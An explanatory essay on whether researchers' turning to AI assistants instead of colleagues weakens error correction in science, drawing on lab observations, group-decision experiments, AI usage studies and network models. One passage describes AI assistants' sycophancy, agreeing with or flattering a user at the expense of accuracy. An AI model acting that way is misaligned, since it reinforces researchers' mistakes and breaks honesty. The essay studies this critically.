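# What happens to error correction when researchers consult AI assistants instead of colleagues

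## How colleagues catch each other's mistakes

Error correction in research means noticing a mistaken idea, argument, analysis or result and then dropping or repairing it. Researchers do some of this alone, but much of it depends on other people, such as an office-mate who doubts the premise, a co-author who reruns the numbers, an anonymous reviewer, or a rival team that cannot get the same result. Many of the questions, half-formed ideas and drafts that researchers once took to a colleague now go to a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This is substitution if the researcher asks the assistant instead of the colleague, and addition if she asks both. The colleague can still object if both are asked, but may never hear of the idea under substitution, so the effect on error correction depends first on what colleagues were contributing.

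### Where other people can stop a mistake

Suppose a doctoral student has twenty years of hospital records and wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug slows memory loss in old age.

A researcher planning to study memory loss with hospital records mentions her plan at lunch before she opens the data. A colleague who once worked with the same records tells her that the hospital switched to a different memory test halfway through, which makes earlier and later scores hard to compare. The problem ended his own project and he never published it, so she could not easily have looked it up. The choice of question also affects idea diversity, which is how much a group's ideas differ from one another. If everyone in her department studies memory loss through blood pressure, each project may be sound, but the department will be slow to find out that blood pressure was the wrong place to look.

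Some months later she finds that patients on the drug lost memory more slowly. She talks it through with an office-mate who has always thought that the drug does nothing for the brain. Because he doubts the drug works, he looks for another explanation and soon finds one. People who take a daily pill for years tend to keep their appointments, and they may be healthier in other ways too. The student could have thought of this herself, but she liked her result and had no reason to look for another explanation.

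A lab-mate then borrows her code for a different study and discovers that it counts patients with two hospital numbers twice. Nobody had asked him to check it. Unrequested criticism can catch mistakes that requested help would miss, because a researcher asks for help where she suspects trouble, and she trusted the part of the code that double counted. In mathematics, the equivalent is a reader who goes through a proof line by line because he wants to use it. In a laboratory, more can go wrong before any analysis starts. *The Cycle of Doubt* (2025), a study of scientists at work, describes preparing samples, carrying out chemical syntheses and operating instruments as "riddled with potential failures".

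When a researcher submits a paper to a journal, the editor sends it to a few specialists for peer review. Reviewers miss many errors, but they have more reason to object than her friends do, because the editor has asked them to find faults and they don't have to share an office with her afterwards. They also haven't spent a year listening to her explain why the analysis is right. Two checks are independent if an error missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. An outside reviewer probably comes closer to this than a labmate who learned statistics from the same supervisor.

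Replication is the last chance to catch a mistake. Another team repeats the study with new data, perhaps from a hospital in another country. This can expose a fluke that no reader of the paper could have detected, but it is slow and expensive, and other people may have built on the result by the time it happens. A colleague's remark at lunch would have been free, but published papers don't record such remarks, so their effect is hard to measure.

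### Dunbar's year in four laboratories

In *How scientists think* (1997), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent observing the informal part of this process in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. Before a weekly lab meeting, he interviewed the scientist due to present, asking what they thought their data meant and what they would do next. He recorded the meeting, then interviewed the scientist again to see what had changed. He followed 19 projects and came to regard the meetings as a much more accurate record of a lab's thinking than its notebooks or papers.

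At one talk in an HIV laboratory, a post-doctoral researcher drew 11 general conclusions about how the virus operates from five sets of findings. The other members altered seven of them, narrowing three, widening one, replacing two and discarding one. Dunbar saw challenges like these in all four labs. Members also reached conclusions together, and in the HIV lab about 30% of inferences combined premises from more than one person.

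Dunbar was especially interested in results that nobody had predicted. Volunteers in reasoning experiments tend to look for evidence that fits the hypothesis they already hold, and many psychologists assumed that scientists do the same. Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker went through four meetings of one lab and found 40 results for which the presenter had made a prediction. Eighteen of them contradicted it. Lab members had 176 exchanges about these 18 surprises, or roughly ten each, and 23 about the 22 expected results, or roughly one each. Ten of the surprises were different in kind from what the presenter had expected, and eight of those ten prompted a new hypothesis. Surprises seem to have been common in this sort of work. Times Higher Education later reported that more than half of the experiments discussed in six years of Dunbar's recordings had produced one.

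Scientists did, however, ignore an unexpected result when it came early in a project and contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment running. They paid attention if it came late or threatened a central belief of the field.

At one lab meeting, a post-doctoral researcher presented a result he could not explain. He had expected immune cells that cause a heart disease to travel to the heart, and cells that cause a joint disease to travel to the joints, but he found both kinds in both places. The head of the lab asked what the two kinds of cell had in common. Others joined in, and together they distinguished getting into an organ from starting the disease once there, which everyone had been treating as one thing. A week later, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about. He never recalled that the group had reasoned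 it out together. This is only one man's memory, but it suggests caution about surveys that ask researchers how much their colleagues contribute, because researchers may not be aware of some of the help they received.

The differences in knowledge that proved useful were fairly small. Of the 99 analogies Dunbar counted in 16 meetings, 97 stayed within biology, and 57 of those were comparisons with another organism. The lab members had overlapping training and slightly different expertise. But Dunbar also observed that labs of like-minded people gain less from discussion, according to *How real science labs work* (2014), a blog post on his research.

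Dunbar chose these labs because they were outstanding, and he had no comparison group of equally good scientists who worked without meetings. His count for the HIV talk also doesn't show that the seven altered conclusions were better than the originals. His study is good evidence that colleagues change scientists' conclusions, but weaker evidence that they improve them. Testing for improvement requires tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer.

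### When a group holds the answer and misses it

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes and the other two had four each, while all three had four unattractive ones. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read all four of A's unattractive attributes but only two of the eight attractive ones, with a different two going to each person. The members of these groups still had all the information between them, but only 18% of the groups chose A.

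Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus attributed the failure to how facts come up in conversation. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, a fact that all four members know has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, and a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. People also prefer to mention facts that favour the option they already like. Both tendencies worked against A. In the groups whose information pointed towards candidate B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

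So the only colleague who knows about the changed memory test may never mention it in the meeting. Whether he does matters a great deal. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to solve a similar problem, choosing which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that the quality of the decision depended only on how much of the unshared information the group discussed. It may help if the colleagues know each other. In an experiment about a criminal case, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups of strangers were best at identifying the culprit when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other were best when each member had clues of their own.

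Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help by bringing out the missing facts, so they gave some groups information that should have split them between B and C. Disagreement did not help. Of those groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups that leaned towards B from the start, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the groups were not split very cleanly, because the experimenters could influence members' preferences only through what they gave them to read.

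Two decades later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues ran a better test in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Participants chose an airline pilot from four applicants. Each person studied a partial file and privately named a favourite. The experimenters then put people into groups of three, already knowing who disagreed with whom.

| Members' favourites before discussion | Groups that chose the best applicant |
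|---|---|
| All the same, and wrong | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different, and all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different, with one member right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups whose members had the complete files chose correctly. In the middle row's groups, nobody began with the right answer, so no member could persuade the others of it. Disagreement still helped, apparently because it kept people talking. Groups with some disagreement discussed the applicants for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One unanimous group compared favourites, found that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any facts about the applicants. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

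The gain from disagreement among people who were all wrong is only just statistically significant, and about three-quarters of those groups still failed. The participants were also students who knew that a correct answer existed, whereas researchers often don't know whether one does. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of disagreement, which the office-mate in the invented project supplied. He was useful partly because of what he knew about patients and partly just because he did not believe the result. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues also cite reviews in which a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against the plan, improved group decisions, so the disagreement may not have to be sincere.

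### Judging other people's arguments

The student had the same facts about pill-takers as her office-mate, but it took the office-mate to find the flaw. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and deciding when to let them persuade us. A person who is trying to persuade looks for points on her own side and stops when she has something that sounds adequate, because the listener will object if it isn't. The listener has reason to be choosier, since she might be misled. On this account, one-sided reasoning does little harm when someone on the other side checks it, but a good deal of harm when a person reasons alone.

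Their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people solve it alone. In some experiments groups reached 80%, and transcripts show that members gave up their first answer only after someone had argued them out of it. The difference between these results and the hidden-profile results may be explained by the tasks. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can demonstrate the solution to the rest of the group, but nobody can prove that a candidate is the best. Research involves both kinds of problem. A double-counted patient is like the card puzzle, and choosing a research question is more like choosing a candidate, so discussion should be more reliable for fixing code than for fixing a research agenda.

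Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested the double standard directly. Volunteers solved five short logic problems online and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an argument that supposedly came from another participant. One of these arguments was actually their own, and the screen told them that they had originally given a different answer. About half said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument, and 58% did so in a second experiment. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than their arguments for right ones, by 66% to 41% in the first experiment.

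The people who noticed the switch had more often been right originally, so the figures come from a somewhat weaker set of reasoners than the full sample. Professional scientists might also do better, although Mercier and Heintz (2013) argue in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* that they share the ordinary bias towards their own side. They cite a 1977 experiment in which physical scientists and psychologists had to discover a simple rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Fewer than 40% did, and many kept hypotheses that the evidence had already ruled out. Mercier and Heintz concede that the puzzle had nothing to do with the participants' fields. Dunbar's biologists took awkward results much more seriously, though he was observing them in front of their colleagues.

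In the experiment by Trouche and his colleagues, participants believed both that the argument was someone else's and that they themselves held a different view. The second belief may have mattered more. People examine an argument more closely when they disagree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it, so a colleague who already agrees with the student may be no stricter a reader than she is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion improves a group's performance when members want the same outcome and disagree about something. Mercier and Sperber expect the reverse when everyone already agrees, because each person adds another argument for the shared view, no one tests any of them, and everyone leaves more confident. This prediction matters for AI assistants because they have a known weakness for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with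 or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A student who took her memory result to a sycophantic assistant could come away with several new reasons to believe it without being asked who takes the pills.

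## How far questions have moved from colleagues to assistants

Most researchers now have an AI assistant to consult. In a Wiley survey of more than 2,400 researchers, cited in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026), 84% used AI tools for their work and 80% used general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI (2026) counted nearly 1.3 million people a week discussing advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT in January 2026. Weekly messages on these subjects had grown from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million over the previous year.

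Figures on AI use show which kinds of questions these people ask assistants, but they can't by themselves establish whether these people ask their colleagues less. A chemist who asks ChatGPT about a strange measurement might otherwise have asked the person at the next bench, searched the literature or let the question drop. The question has moved from a colleague to ChatGPT only in the first case, and only if the chemist doesn't ask the colleague as well.

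### What scientists ask assistants for

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a free OpenAI plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Much of this use probably replaces web searches or working through difficult papers alone, rather than questions to colleagues, since few people would interrupt a colleague for help tidying a paragraph.

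The study's most quoted figure is that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The threshold for counting a scientist was low, at three messages about ideas during the study, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a summary of the findings by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. In OpenAI figures for June and July 2026 that Bianchini and Coroama cite, ideas and hypotheses made up about 7% of scientists' requests to ChatGPT. But researchers don't choose a new question very often, and one conversation about what to study can matter more than many about code.

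In about 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had, and in another 35% they asked for help with a specific question they supplied. So about seven in ten began with something the scientist had already thought of, which is also what people bring to an office-mate. In a further 23%, scientists asked ChatGPT to propose the research question. Scientists followed up on about a third of all their requests, asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the request required more expertise.

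Over a quarter of the scientists also used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news story about the study, 许 (2026) treats this as peer review and quotes the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik, who found it worrying because many journals restrict or forbid it. If it is peer review, the substitution is unusual because the manuscript's author has not chosen to consult an assistant and may believe that a specialist read every page.

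The 1,819 scientists had signed up for an AI plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most. OpenAI's software sorted their messages into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories. This protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the sorting by hand. Liao, a paid OpenAI contractor, told reporters that how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers remained an important open question.

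Google researchers found similarly heavy use in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which combined 15 million interactions with the assistant Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output, a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift towards safer questions. A researcher with twenty plausible hypotheses and money to test two might ask a colleague which ones are hopeless, but she might also ask Gemini.

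Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, was the third company to publish usage data. Its *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used Claude most for work it already did well, and less for the problems they considered hardest, according to the summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). They may therefore still take their hardest questions to other people, or to nobody. A usage log starts when a scientist opens the assistant, so it doesn't record conversations she had beforehand or decided not to have.

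### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Its most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now well out of date. A prominent theme of the interviews was that employees now asked Claude first when they had questions they would once have asked colleagues. One employee reported asking "way more questions" than before and taking 80 to 90% of them to Claude.

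Questions to colleagues may have fallen by less than 80 to 90%, because the employee may now ask more questions in total. Suppose the employee used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty in all. If 80% of the fifty go to Claude, colleagues still get ten. If the total has only doubled to twenty, they get four. In general, when the total grows by a factor g and a share s goes to Claude, colleagues get g × (1 − s) times as many questions as before. For colleagues to get as many as before, the total must grow fivefold if Claude's share is 80% and tenfold if it is 90%. The employee gave no totals, so we can't tell whether the questions to Claude replaced questions to colleagues or were additional. Another employee was clearer about the drop, and described depending on the team 80% less while still talking to them about the "crucial" remaining 20%.

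About half of the interviewees said that collaboration in their teams had not changed. One interviewee still met people to share context and choose directions, and expected that to continue. Others had less contact with colleagues, though Anthropic did not report what proportion. One of them worked with Claude far more than with any colleague.

Some of the questions staff asked Claude were probably ones they used to keep to themselves. One interviewee liked not having to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time. Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, including small tools and data charts that were nice to have but not worth building by hand. Questions about that work would not otherwise have gone to colleagues.

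On the other hand, an employee who would rather ask a person may not get the chance if their teammates are in the habit of sending questions to Claude. One complained that the common response to a question had become "have you asked Claude?"

Sometimes a whole piece of work moved from colleagues to an assistant. A back-end engineer built a complicated user interface with Claude, which surprised the company's designers. They might have spotted problems if he had come to them at the start. But another employee said that a process of building, scheduling meetings and revising that once took a couple of weeks could now be done in a couple of hours, with colleagues present to comment. Those colleagues saw a working version while it was still easy to change.

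Several people mentioned the effect on mentoring. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to him with questions less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster. He may also know less about what they are doing. When a junior colleague asks how to join two data tables, the senior one learns which tables she is using and can tell her if one is unreliable. She would not have asked about that, just as the student with the hospital records did not ask anyone to check for double-counted patients.

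Most of the questions that moved from colleagues to assistants in 2025 were probably about code. Among survey respondents, 55% used Claude every day to fix errors in code and 42% to understand existing code, while people said they mostly kept high-level thinking and design for themselves. But the share of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10% between February and August 2025. Interviewees also described bouncing ideas off Claude, much as they would with a colleague.

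The sample was not random. Of the 132 participants, 68 answered a notice on internal chat channels, and the other 64 came from 207 people whom the researchers messaged directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. People with strong feelings for or against Claude were more likely to take part. Participants also knew that their employer, which sells Claude, could see who had said what. This is a reason to discount their praise somewhat, though it casts less doubt on their regrets about seeing less of each other. The interviews are good evidence that some Anthropic employees consult Claude instead of colleagues, but not of how often they do. The findings may not apply to researchers elsewhere, because Anthropic is an AI company with early access to its own tools, and software is easier to test than most research.

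Anthropic also worried that staff, who need coding skill to check Claude's work, may lose that skill by relying on Claude. It called this the "paradox of supervision". When it published the study in December 2025, the company was still discussing with staff how to bring teams together and support their development, and it expected to share more concrete plans in 2026.

### Fewer authors credited with the idea

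If researchers need each other less, fewer of them might take part in each stage of a project. Many journals publish a statement of what each author did. PLOS ONE, a large journal that covers most of science, has used the same 14 standard roles in these statements since 2018. Bianchini and Coroama collected the statements from 117,211 of its papers published between 2018 and 2025, leaving out papers with a single author or more than 100. They grouped the roles into six tasks. One of these, "ideation", combines conceptualization (forming the idea and aims) and methodology. For each paper, they calculated the share of authors credited with each task.

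They then used an event study, a method that compares the years before and after some event with a reference year. The event here is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and 2022 is the reference year. In simplified form, their model is

share of authors credited = constant + β(year) + team characteristics + field + error

with β(2022) set to zero. The team characteristics are the number of authors, the number of countries they work in, and their average experience and publication record. So β(2025) is the difference between papers from 2025 and papers from 2022 that these characteristics and the field leave unexplained. For ideation it was −0.026, a fall of 2.6 percentage points.

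If the share had already been falling in 2019, ChatGPT would be a poor explanation for a fall in 2025. For ideation, the coefficients for 2018 to 2021 were indistinguishable from zero, and the later ones were significantly below a straight line drawn through the earlier years. The other tasks had more varied histories.

| Task | Trend before ChatGPT | Share of authors credited, 2025 compared with 2022 |
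|---|---|---|
| Writing | Rising | 2.7 points lower |
| Ideation | Flat | 2.6 points lower |
| Coordination | Flat | 1.4 points lower |
| Execution | Flat or slightly falling | 0.9 points lower |
| Data and coding | Rising | About the same |
| Funding and resources | Falling | No clear effect |

These changes are small. In 2018 and 2019, about two-thirds of a paper's authors were credited with ideation. At the recent average of roughly six authors per paper, a fall of 2.6 percentage points means that about one paper in six credits one fewer author with ideation.

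The result for data and coding fits the explanation less well. Bianchini and Coroama expected AI to affect analysis, coding and writing more than ideation, because assistants are so useful for those tasks. Yet after a dip, the share credited with data and coding had returned to its 2022 level by 2025. The share had been climbing before 2022, so they interpret this as AI interrupting a rise. That may be right, but an explanation that allows for both a fall in one task and a plateau in another is harder to test.

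Co-authors also came to share fewer tasks. For each pair of authors, the researchers divided the number of tasks both had done by the number either had done. The average was about 0.52 and rising before ChatGPT, but by 2025 it was 0.018 lower than in 2022. Overlap matters for error correction because a co-author who has worked on the analysis is better placed to notice a fault in it. The closest role to error correction on the standard list is validation, but the six-task grouping puts it under execution, along with laboratory work, statistics and drawing figures.

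The changes appeared mainly in newly formed teams, where the share of members credited with ideation fell by 2.7 points. Teams that had published together before did not depart significantly from their earlier trends in any of the six tasks. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that established teams have settled habits about who does what, whereas new teams can plan around AI from the start. Their definition of a new team is broad and covers 87% of the papers. If three people have written ten papers with a fourth, they count as a new team the first time they publish without her. The contrast also depends on the statistical adjustments. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, the unadjusted share credited with ideation fell by about two points in both kinds of team. Established teams grew from 4.2 to 4.9 members on average over the same period, and larger teams tend to credit a smaller share of their members.

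The design's main weakness is its lack of a control group. ChatGPT became available to nearly every researcher at once, so Bianchini and Coroama could not track the credits of similar teams without it over the same years. Anything else that changed science after 2022 could have contributed, and the pandemic is an obvious candidate. They left 2020 and 2021 out of their simple before-and-after comparison because COVID-19 had disrupted collaboration, but those two years supply half of the baseline for their trend lines. Timing is also a problem, because many papers published in 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT existed. Bianchini and Coroama say that the coincidence in time does not establish cause, but they know of no other development that would fit the size, timing and pattern of the changes.

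They also could not tell which teams used AI. They tried two methods of detecting it from the text of the papers, but gave up when both flagged papers written before the technology was available. When they analysed 21 fields separately, participation in ideation departed clearly from its earlier trend in only four: medicine, computer science, economics and materials science. Medicine supplied more than a third of all papers. An effect is harder to detect in smaller fields, so the other 17 may have changed too.

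Even a perfect measurement of credits would miss most of what colleagues do for each other. The credits are yes-or-no entries that authors negotiate among themselves, so an author who shaped the whole idea gets the same entry as one who made a suggestion. Credits for conceptualization could fall because a team became stricter about giving them, even if its members talked as much as before, and they could stay the same after the members stopped talking. The statements also cover only authors, which would leave out the colleague at lunch who knew about the changed memory test and the office-mate who asked who takes the pills.

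### The missing count of conversations

None of these studies reports the simplest useful figures, which are how many questions researchers asked colleagues before they had an assistant and how many they ask them now. The company logs cover only exchanges with the assistant, the PLOS ONE credits record roles rather than questions, and the Anthropic interviews rely on memory.

People's memories are weak evidence of whether they consult colleagues less than they used to. Someone who doesn't notice getting help, like the post-doctoral researcher in Dunbar's study, is unlikely to notice when it stops. An employee who says collaboration hasn't changed may be thinking of the weekly meetings, which are still in the calendar, and forgetting the five-minute interruptions that used to happen between them.

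A count of questions would not be enough either, because a colleague's answer matters more for some questions than for others. Error correction probably suffers very little if a researcher stops asking colleagues how to rotate the labels on a graph, but it could suffer a great deal if she stops describing her plan to people who have used the same data. A count would record each change as one question fewer. Judging the difference requires knowing what the colleague would have said, including any objections the researcher didn't ask for.

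Dunbar's recordings come closest to what such a study would need, but he made them in the 1990s. Most other labs have no record of how their members talked before 2022, so a lab that began recording its meetings today would have little to compare the recordings with.

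## The case that error correction suffers

Critics of AI in research worry mainly that a researcher who relies on an assistant may stop noticing what she doesn't understand, and that if everyone in her field relies on the same few assistants, there may be nobody left who sees things differently enough to point it out. Both could happen even if the assistants were very accurate.

### Three illusions

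The best-known version of the argument appeared in Nature. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett, who has used machine learning for years, collected scientists' proposals for using AI. The scientists wanted it to digest the literature, suggest hypotheses, stand in for data that are hard to collect, analyse datasets too large for people, and judge papers. Messeri and Crockett see little risk in using AI for routine emails or for code the user could have written, but they worry about scientists who trust AI as they would trust a knowledgeable colleague.

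Everyone depends on things that other people understand, and this can lead people to overestimate their own understanding. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had told them how it worked. Other studies found that people who search the internet for explanations mistake access to information for knowledge, and that students who answer test questions with AI assistance overestimate what they know.

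Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" when people overestimate how well they could explain something. In Messeri and Crockett's example, a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy believes that she understands the phenomenon. The student with the hospital records could make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant builds her a model that predicts memory loss very well, and the blood-pressure drug is one of its best predictors. The model may be accurate only because people who take the drug also keep their appointments. If her office-mate asked how the drug protects the brain, she would have to try to explain it and might find that she couldn't.

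Scientists under the illusion of exploratory breadth think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing. Messeri and Crockett compare this to the growth of online studies in social science, which made questionnaires more common than observations of behaviour because questionnaires are easy to put online. An assistant might give the student fifty hypotheses to test on her records. The search would feel thorough even if the answer lay in something the hospital never recorded, such as who sorts the patients' pills.

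The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view or can represent every point of view. An editor might use AI to judge papers because human reviewers have favourites, and instead get preferences that come from the tool's developers and training data. According to Messeri and Crockett, scientists made a similar mistake when most of them came from similar backgrounds. They took their shared outlook for a neutral one, and the error became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined them.

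Of the three illusions, the illusion of explanatory depth has the strongest experimental support. Messeri and Crockett argue for the other two mostly from precedent, and they did not measure how often working scientists suffer from any of them.

### Why accurate answers would not be enough

Messeri and Crockett say that these illusions would persist even if AI models became more sophisticated or stopped hallucinating (making up false statements). More human-like tools might make the illusions worse, because people would trust such tools more. When an interviewer raised the same point in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett compared science to farming. Planting a single crop is efficient, but one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Science could become a similar monoculture if researchers all chose questions that suited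 AI, or if AI replaced people who would have approached a question differently.

Suppose everyone who studies hospital records asks the same assistant what to do about patients who miss appointments, and it recommends the standard textbook method. The advice contains no factual error, but the method may have a small bias, and if every team uses it, every study will share that bias. The studies will then agree with each other, as will any replication that uses the same method. Normally somebody would have used a different method, perhaps out of habit, and got a puzzling result that could have exposed the bias.

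Crockett was still making the case in November 2026, at a University of Pennsylvania symposium that Ross (2026) reported on in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*. She also asked there why we expect so little "from ourselves and each other".

In *After science*, Evans and Duede argue that our ability to control nature is beginning to outpace our understanding of it, and that in some cases control may not require understanding. Curiosity used to drive people towards new questions and methods, but it may fade if an algorithm can deliver results without it. This matters for error correction because people who don't know why a treatment works may have to wait for it to fail, when understanding it would often have let them predict where. According to a summary from the University of Chicago, where James Evans is a sociologist, he is also concerned that AI's efficiency will lead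 scientists to use the same methods and settle too early on established ideas. He and his colleagues studied 41.3 million papers and found that the range of topics had narrowed with AI use.

In 2026, *Nature* published *Will AI spark a scientific renaissance*, an opinion piece which points out that small groups with good AI systems can now do work that once took large interdisciplinary teams. The piece describes two possible futures, according to the Hebrew news report *יותר מאמרים, פחות רעיונות?* (בליזובסקי, 2026): researchers may cross into each other's fields more easily, or laboratories around the world may use the same tools to produce similar studies. Another 2026 commentary, *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, says that evaluators have in some cases found less scientific merit in papers that used AI.

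For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Evans's team had AI models generate ideas from scientists' recent papers and asked the scientists to rate them. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that something has no effect, though people do so fairly freely. The office-mate's objection began with such a hypothesis. A researcher can ask an assistant to argue that her drug does nothing, but she has to think of asking.

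### What criticism needs from a community

The philosopher Helen Longino explained in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) why a community needs people who think differently. Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and people rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. The student's data supported her hypothesis only if people who take a daily pill are otherwise like people who don't. Longino therefore treats objectivity as something that communities have to a greater or lesser degree, depending on four conditions:

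- Critics have recognized public places to object, such as journals and conferences.
- The community responds to criticism, and its beliefs change over time as a result.
- Members share some standards, so that a critic can appeal to something the other side accepts.
- Intellectual authority is spread fairly evenly, so that a view cannot win just because powerful people hold it.

Longino was writing about people, but a private conversation with an assistant seems to meet these conditions poorly. An objection from the assistant reaches one researcher, who can ignore it without anyone knowing. If she accepts it and drops the idea, another team may try the same idea later. Other researchers can't easily examine the standards behind the objection, and those standards may change when the company releases a new model. If most of a field defers to one assistant, its view may prevail without anyone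 having defended it in public. But journals and conferences still exist, and the effect depends largely on whether the researcher also takes her idea to them and whether the people there have consulted the same assistant.

The critics Longino describes look for mistakes. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that variety is useful even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose ten researchers are looking for a cure, and their best method has a 60% chance of success if they all work on it. Seven people can do most of what ten can, so if three switch to a method that all ten consider worse, the best method's chance might fall only to 55%. If the three have a 20% chance with the other method, and the two efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.45 × 0.80) = 64%, which is higher than the 60% chance when all ten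 work on the best method.

Researchers need a reason to pursue a theory that seems unlikely to succeed. Kitcher's answer was credit, as Zollman (2007) explains in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Science rewards whoever succeeds first, so an ambitious researcher may prefer a long shot with few competitors. Zollman disliked the idea that good science requires people to pursue theories they think are wrong. He showed that a community can also stay divided between theories, at least for a while, if its members don't all see each other's results.

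### How a well-connected community can drop the better method

Zollman's model, which he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, has an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher starts with some degree of belief that the new treatment is better and uses whichever treatment she expects to work better. She then sees her own results and those of the researchers she is connected to, updates her belief by Bayes's rule, and chooses again. Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so if everyone goes back to the old treatment, nobody will find out even if the new one is better.

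In Zollman's example, two of four researchers, C and D, think the new treatment is probably better and try it, while A and B stay with the old one. The new treatment is better, but C and D both happen to get results that count slightly against it. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

D's starting belief of 0.66 is equivalent to odds of 1.94 to 1 (0.66/0.34). Each bad result multiplies the odds by two-thirds (0.4/0.6). After two bad results, the odds are 0.86 to 1, a belief of 0.46, and D gives up. After her own bad result alone, they would be 1.29 to 1, a belief of 0.56, and she would continue.

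| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After everyone sees both bad results | If C and D don't see each other's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone sees every result, all four beliefs fall below 0.5 and the group abandons the better treatment, even though nobody has reasoned badly. The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If C and D can't see each other's results, D tries again. If her next three results are good, B, who can see them, will raise his or her belief to 0.59 and start using the new treatment too.

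Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each simulation 10,000 times. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than groups where everyone saw all the results, but they took longer. For groups of three to six, he tried every possible pattern of connections and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few researchers, and the others continue to collect evidence.

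### When the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With 1,000 patients per researcher per round, that difference produces one extra success on average, while chance typically moves the result by about 16. When the new treatment's success rate was raised to 51%, a ring of ten researchers did better than a fully connected group by less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% and above the ring had no advantage.

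Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time, but the connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Smaller samples increased the ring's accuracy advantage because they mislead more often. So the effect appears when the community is small, the samples are small and the two methods are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and her colleagues never saw it reverse in Zollman's model, but better-connected groups do better in related models where researchers explore more or some of them are biased.

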